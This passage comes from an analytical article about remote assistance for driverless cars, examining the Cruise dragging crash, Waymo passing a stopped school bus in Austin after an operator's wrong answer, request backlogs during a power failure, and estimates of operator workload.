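It is less clear how the remote staff described the crash to their colleagues. Cruise's incident team first classified it as minor. According to an employee's notes from preparations for a meeting with regulators, the director of systems integrity proposed an answer that attributed the pullover to a "minor collision" label from remote assistance. A person could not have applied that label in time to start the pullover, because the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact. The director may have confused the operators' judgement with the software's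 classification. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that, before its later internal review, Cruise spoke to the operators who had been dealing with the car.

### The car would have had to wait

No display could have prevented the dragging from starting, because the car moved before any operator had connected. An operator who connected five seconds after the impact would have had 3.8 seconds before the final stop, and only 0.8 seconds before the software triggered that stop. This is less time than people in Lu and colleagues' experiments needed to learn where the cars around them were, and it leaves no time to reach for a control.

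The case for rich context would be much stronger if the car had waited. The left camera would have shown the woman's legs, and an operator who saw them would have had an obvious reason to keep the car stopped. A front view alone might have shown an empty road, and the 3D perception model might have been no better. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so a scene drawn from tracked objects would probably have left her out.

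Koopman argues that a short wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic. In the month after the 2 October collision, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise said that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running the new software. Cruise therefore corrected the immediate danger by changing the car's behaviour, without having to establish what was on the operators' screens.

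### How an incomplete clip misled people

The 14-second clip clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car, but it did not show the pullover. Cruise's managers used the clip to argue that the other driver had caused the crash, and its press team drafted a statement that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after the impact. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the press team did not yet know the statement was wrong.

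This incident is good evidence that a partial clip can mislead people who were not there, though the missing footage explains Cruise's incorrect statement only for the first few hours. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise engineer told colleagues that data from the remote assistance session showed the car had stopped and then driven forward one or two car lengths. Managers discussed the dragging that morning, but the press team kept giving reporters the incorrect statement into the afternoon.

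The engineer's discovery also shows that useful evidence had reached the remote centre more than six hours before Cruise's incident team learned what it meant. A message such as "vehicle moved 6 metres after impact" would have drawn attention to what was missing from the account of the collision. The car could have produced it from its wheel sensors without detecting the person underneath.

Even people who watched the full video could miss the dragging. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president, showed it to an adviser to San Francisco's mayor and saw the car move again, but told Quinn Emanuel she had not noticed the dragging. The connection was unreliable, and only one of the video's nine views showed the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials later watched the video without connection problems and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

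California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw had ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that connection trouble may have kept officials from seeing all of it. To a viewer, a video that freezes at the first stop looks much like one that ends there. A remote operator can face the same problem on a weak mobile connection, so the screen should show clearly when the video is no longer live.

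### Waymo in Austin, 12 January 2026

The Austin case is closer to ordinary remote assistance, because the car stopped, sent a question and waited for the answer. The fullest public source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

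At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car, travelling east in the left through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, and then an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed, but Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in this situation.

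The preliminary account establishes the car's question and the operator's answer, but omits which camera feeds the operator opened and how long they looked. It also omits the picture quality, whether the operator used a replay, and the time between question and answer. Waymo's standard tools include live cameras and a rewind function, but this operator may have used only some of them. It is therefore unclear whether the operator had too little context or overlooked something plainly visible on the screen.

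### Why the operator may have said no

Poor visibility at the scene is an unlikely explanation because it was daylight and the weather was clear, though the picture on the operator's screen could still have been bad. One of the cars beside the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms. A still image could also have caught the lights between flashes, but it should have shown the arms if nothing blocked the view.

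Markey's office asks whether a high-latency connection gave the operator outdated information. Ordinary delay is a weak explanation, because Waymo's usual latency is a fraction of a second and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The operator may instead have seen a picture that froze before the arms came out. The office also asks whether the operator held a US driving licence. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and this operator was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is less likely, though still possible.

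The passing cars may have influenced the answer, because an operator who saw them could have concluded that the bus's signals were off. The NTSB reports that one car passed between the question and the answer. Three others may have passed before the operator joined. All five human drivers who passed the bus had a direct view of the street, but they may have misread the situation or ignored the law, so their behaviour was poor evidence of whether the signals were on.

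The wording could also have contributed, more likely through ambiguity than anchoring. "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the operator could not see any signals. Only the first two would be reasons to drive on. Anchoring is probably not the explanation, because the question suggested a school bus with active signals, and an operator who accepted that suggestion would have answered "Yes".

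Habit is another possible explanation. If nearly all questions about school buses concern parked buses with their signals off, operators may come to expect "No" and stop looking carefully. This would be similar to the cry-wolf effect. Waymo could test this by counting how often "Yes" was the right answer to earlier questions of this kind.

The following records would help to distinguish the explanations:

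| Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The operator did not look carefully | Screen recording, with the times of clicks and changes of view |
| The picture was poor or frozen | The video as it appeared on the desk, beside the car's original footage |
| The operator was in a hurry | Handling time, the number of waiting requests, and any performance targets |
| Passing cars influenced the answer | Screen recording, matched to the times when the cars passed |
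| The question was unclear | Answers from other operators to the same footage with different wording |
| The operator pressed the wrong button | Any attempt to correct the answer, and an early interview |

Waymo could also show the original screen and question to 20 operators who had not heard about the case. If the screen would mislead one operator in five, the chance that all 20 would answer correctly is:

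0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

Twenty correct answers would therefore point to a lapse or an unusual distraction, while several wrong ones would suggest a problem with the picture or the question. The test would not reproduce a busy shift, though, and people tend to look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles can reject bad advice. The incident shows only that the ADS did not reject this answer, not that it is unable to reject advice. As with the cones, a vehicle that needed help has little basis for overruling the reply unless its own evidence was already fairly strong.

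Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software was 90% sure the signals were active, and that operators answer 5% of these questions wrongly in either direction. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active would be:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

At that probability, the car should stay where it is and ask again. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would bring the probability down to 5%. Even that may be too high when children are crossing and waiting does little harm. A second operator could help, but both could make the same mistake if they saw the same blurred picture. Opening another camera view or watching until the bus moved off would provide newer evidence.

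Federal agencies were already looking into how Waymo cars behaved around school buses. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software on 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. The car in the January incident also had a fifth-generation system, but it is unclear from the NTSB's account whether it had the update. Two days after that incident, Austin's school district reported another, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

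The NTSB's account, published on 3 March 2026, is preliminary, and the agency had not yet determined a probable cause. The investigation covers the January case and similar incidents in Austin. Comparing them could show whether remote operators' answers were a common problem or whether the cars mostly passed buses without asking an operator.

### A power failure and a blocked ambulance

Remote help can also fail when too many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals in San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an operator to confirm. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

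A rough calculation shows how the amount of context could matter in such a surge. Suppose 500 cars ask for help at the same moment and all 70 of Waymo's operators can answer. At 15 seconds per request, clearing the queue takes:

500 × 15 / 70 ≈ 107 seconds

At 40 seconds per request, it takes nearly five minutes. The cars may then reach another dark signal and have to ask again. An operator needs to see whether a junction is clear before sending a car through it, so a bare alert would not solve the problem.

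The most useful extra information might instead be a map showing that hundreds of cars were sending the same request. An operator who sees one junction at a time cannot tell a broken signal from a power failure. A supervisor with the map could restrict new trips or change how the cars handle dark signals, without waiting for operators to answer each request. The cars would still need to check each junction for traffic and pedestrians.

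Even a short delay can be serious when the stopped car is the obstacle. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin. If an operator needed 40 seconds to connect, understand the scene and suggest a path, the ambulance would lose at least 40 seconds, even if no other requests were waiting. Live side and rear views could help the operator find a safe way to move the car. A first responder beside the car would already know what was wrong and need a fast way to move it.

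To judge whether a better display could have helped, an investigator would need to know when the car detected the ambulance, asked for help, received an answer and moved. A long wait before an operator connected would suggest a problem with staffing or the car's decision about when to ask, while a problem with the display would be more likely if the operator spent a long time looking. If the operator answered quickly but the car didn't move, the problem was probably with the available controls or the ADS.

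Sometimes an operator can see the problem but have no way to solve it. One of Cruise's remote workers told Mathews about a man who sat on a car's bonnet while she was trying to move the car.

### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders are much more likely to hear about an operator's wrong answer when someone other than the company has a record of what happened. In Austin, the school bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. If an operator wrongly tells a car that an open lane is closed, the car may take a pointless detour and nobody outside the company will know. Correct answers also usually go unreported, including any that prevented an injury.

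Figures from Cruise give a rough idea of how many remote assistance sessions the public never sees. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, typically with one session every four to five miles. The company counted more than five million miles of driving before the October crash. At that rate, five million miles would have involved 1 million to 1.25 million sessions. The true number could be quite different, since the rate probably changed over time and some of those miles may have been driven with a driver on board.

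These figures also help check the earlier staffing assumptions. At an average speed of 10 miles per hour, one session every four to five miles means 2 to 2.5 sessions per hour, close to the two requests assumed for each Waymo car. If help took up 2% to 4% of the cars' time, each session lasted 29 to 72 seconds, which overlaps with the 29 to 54 seconds that participants took in DLR's workplace study.

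At Cruise's rate, an operator responsible for 43 cars would have had between 52 and 103 minutes of work per hour. Waymo's ratio of cars to operators would have been barely workable at the lower figure and impossible at the higher one. Cruise's cars often started sessions before they definitely needed help, so some of that time may not have required an operator's full attention. The figures come from Cruise, which was defending its technology against criticism, and they do not measure Waymo's request rate in 2026.

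Incidents cannot show which display is safer without the number of requests and the share that operators answered wrongly. Suppose one company publishes two wrong answers and another publishes ten. The second company may still have the better display if it handled a hundred times as many requests, or it may have reported more of its mistakes. A fair comparison would also need requests of similar difficulty, because choosing a lane around a parked van is usually easier than deciding whether somebody is under the car.
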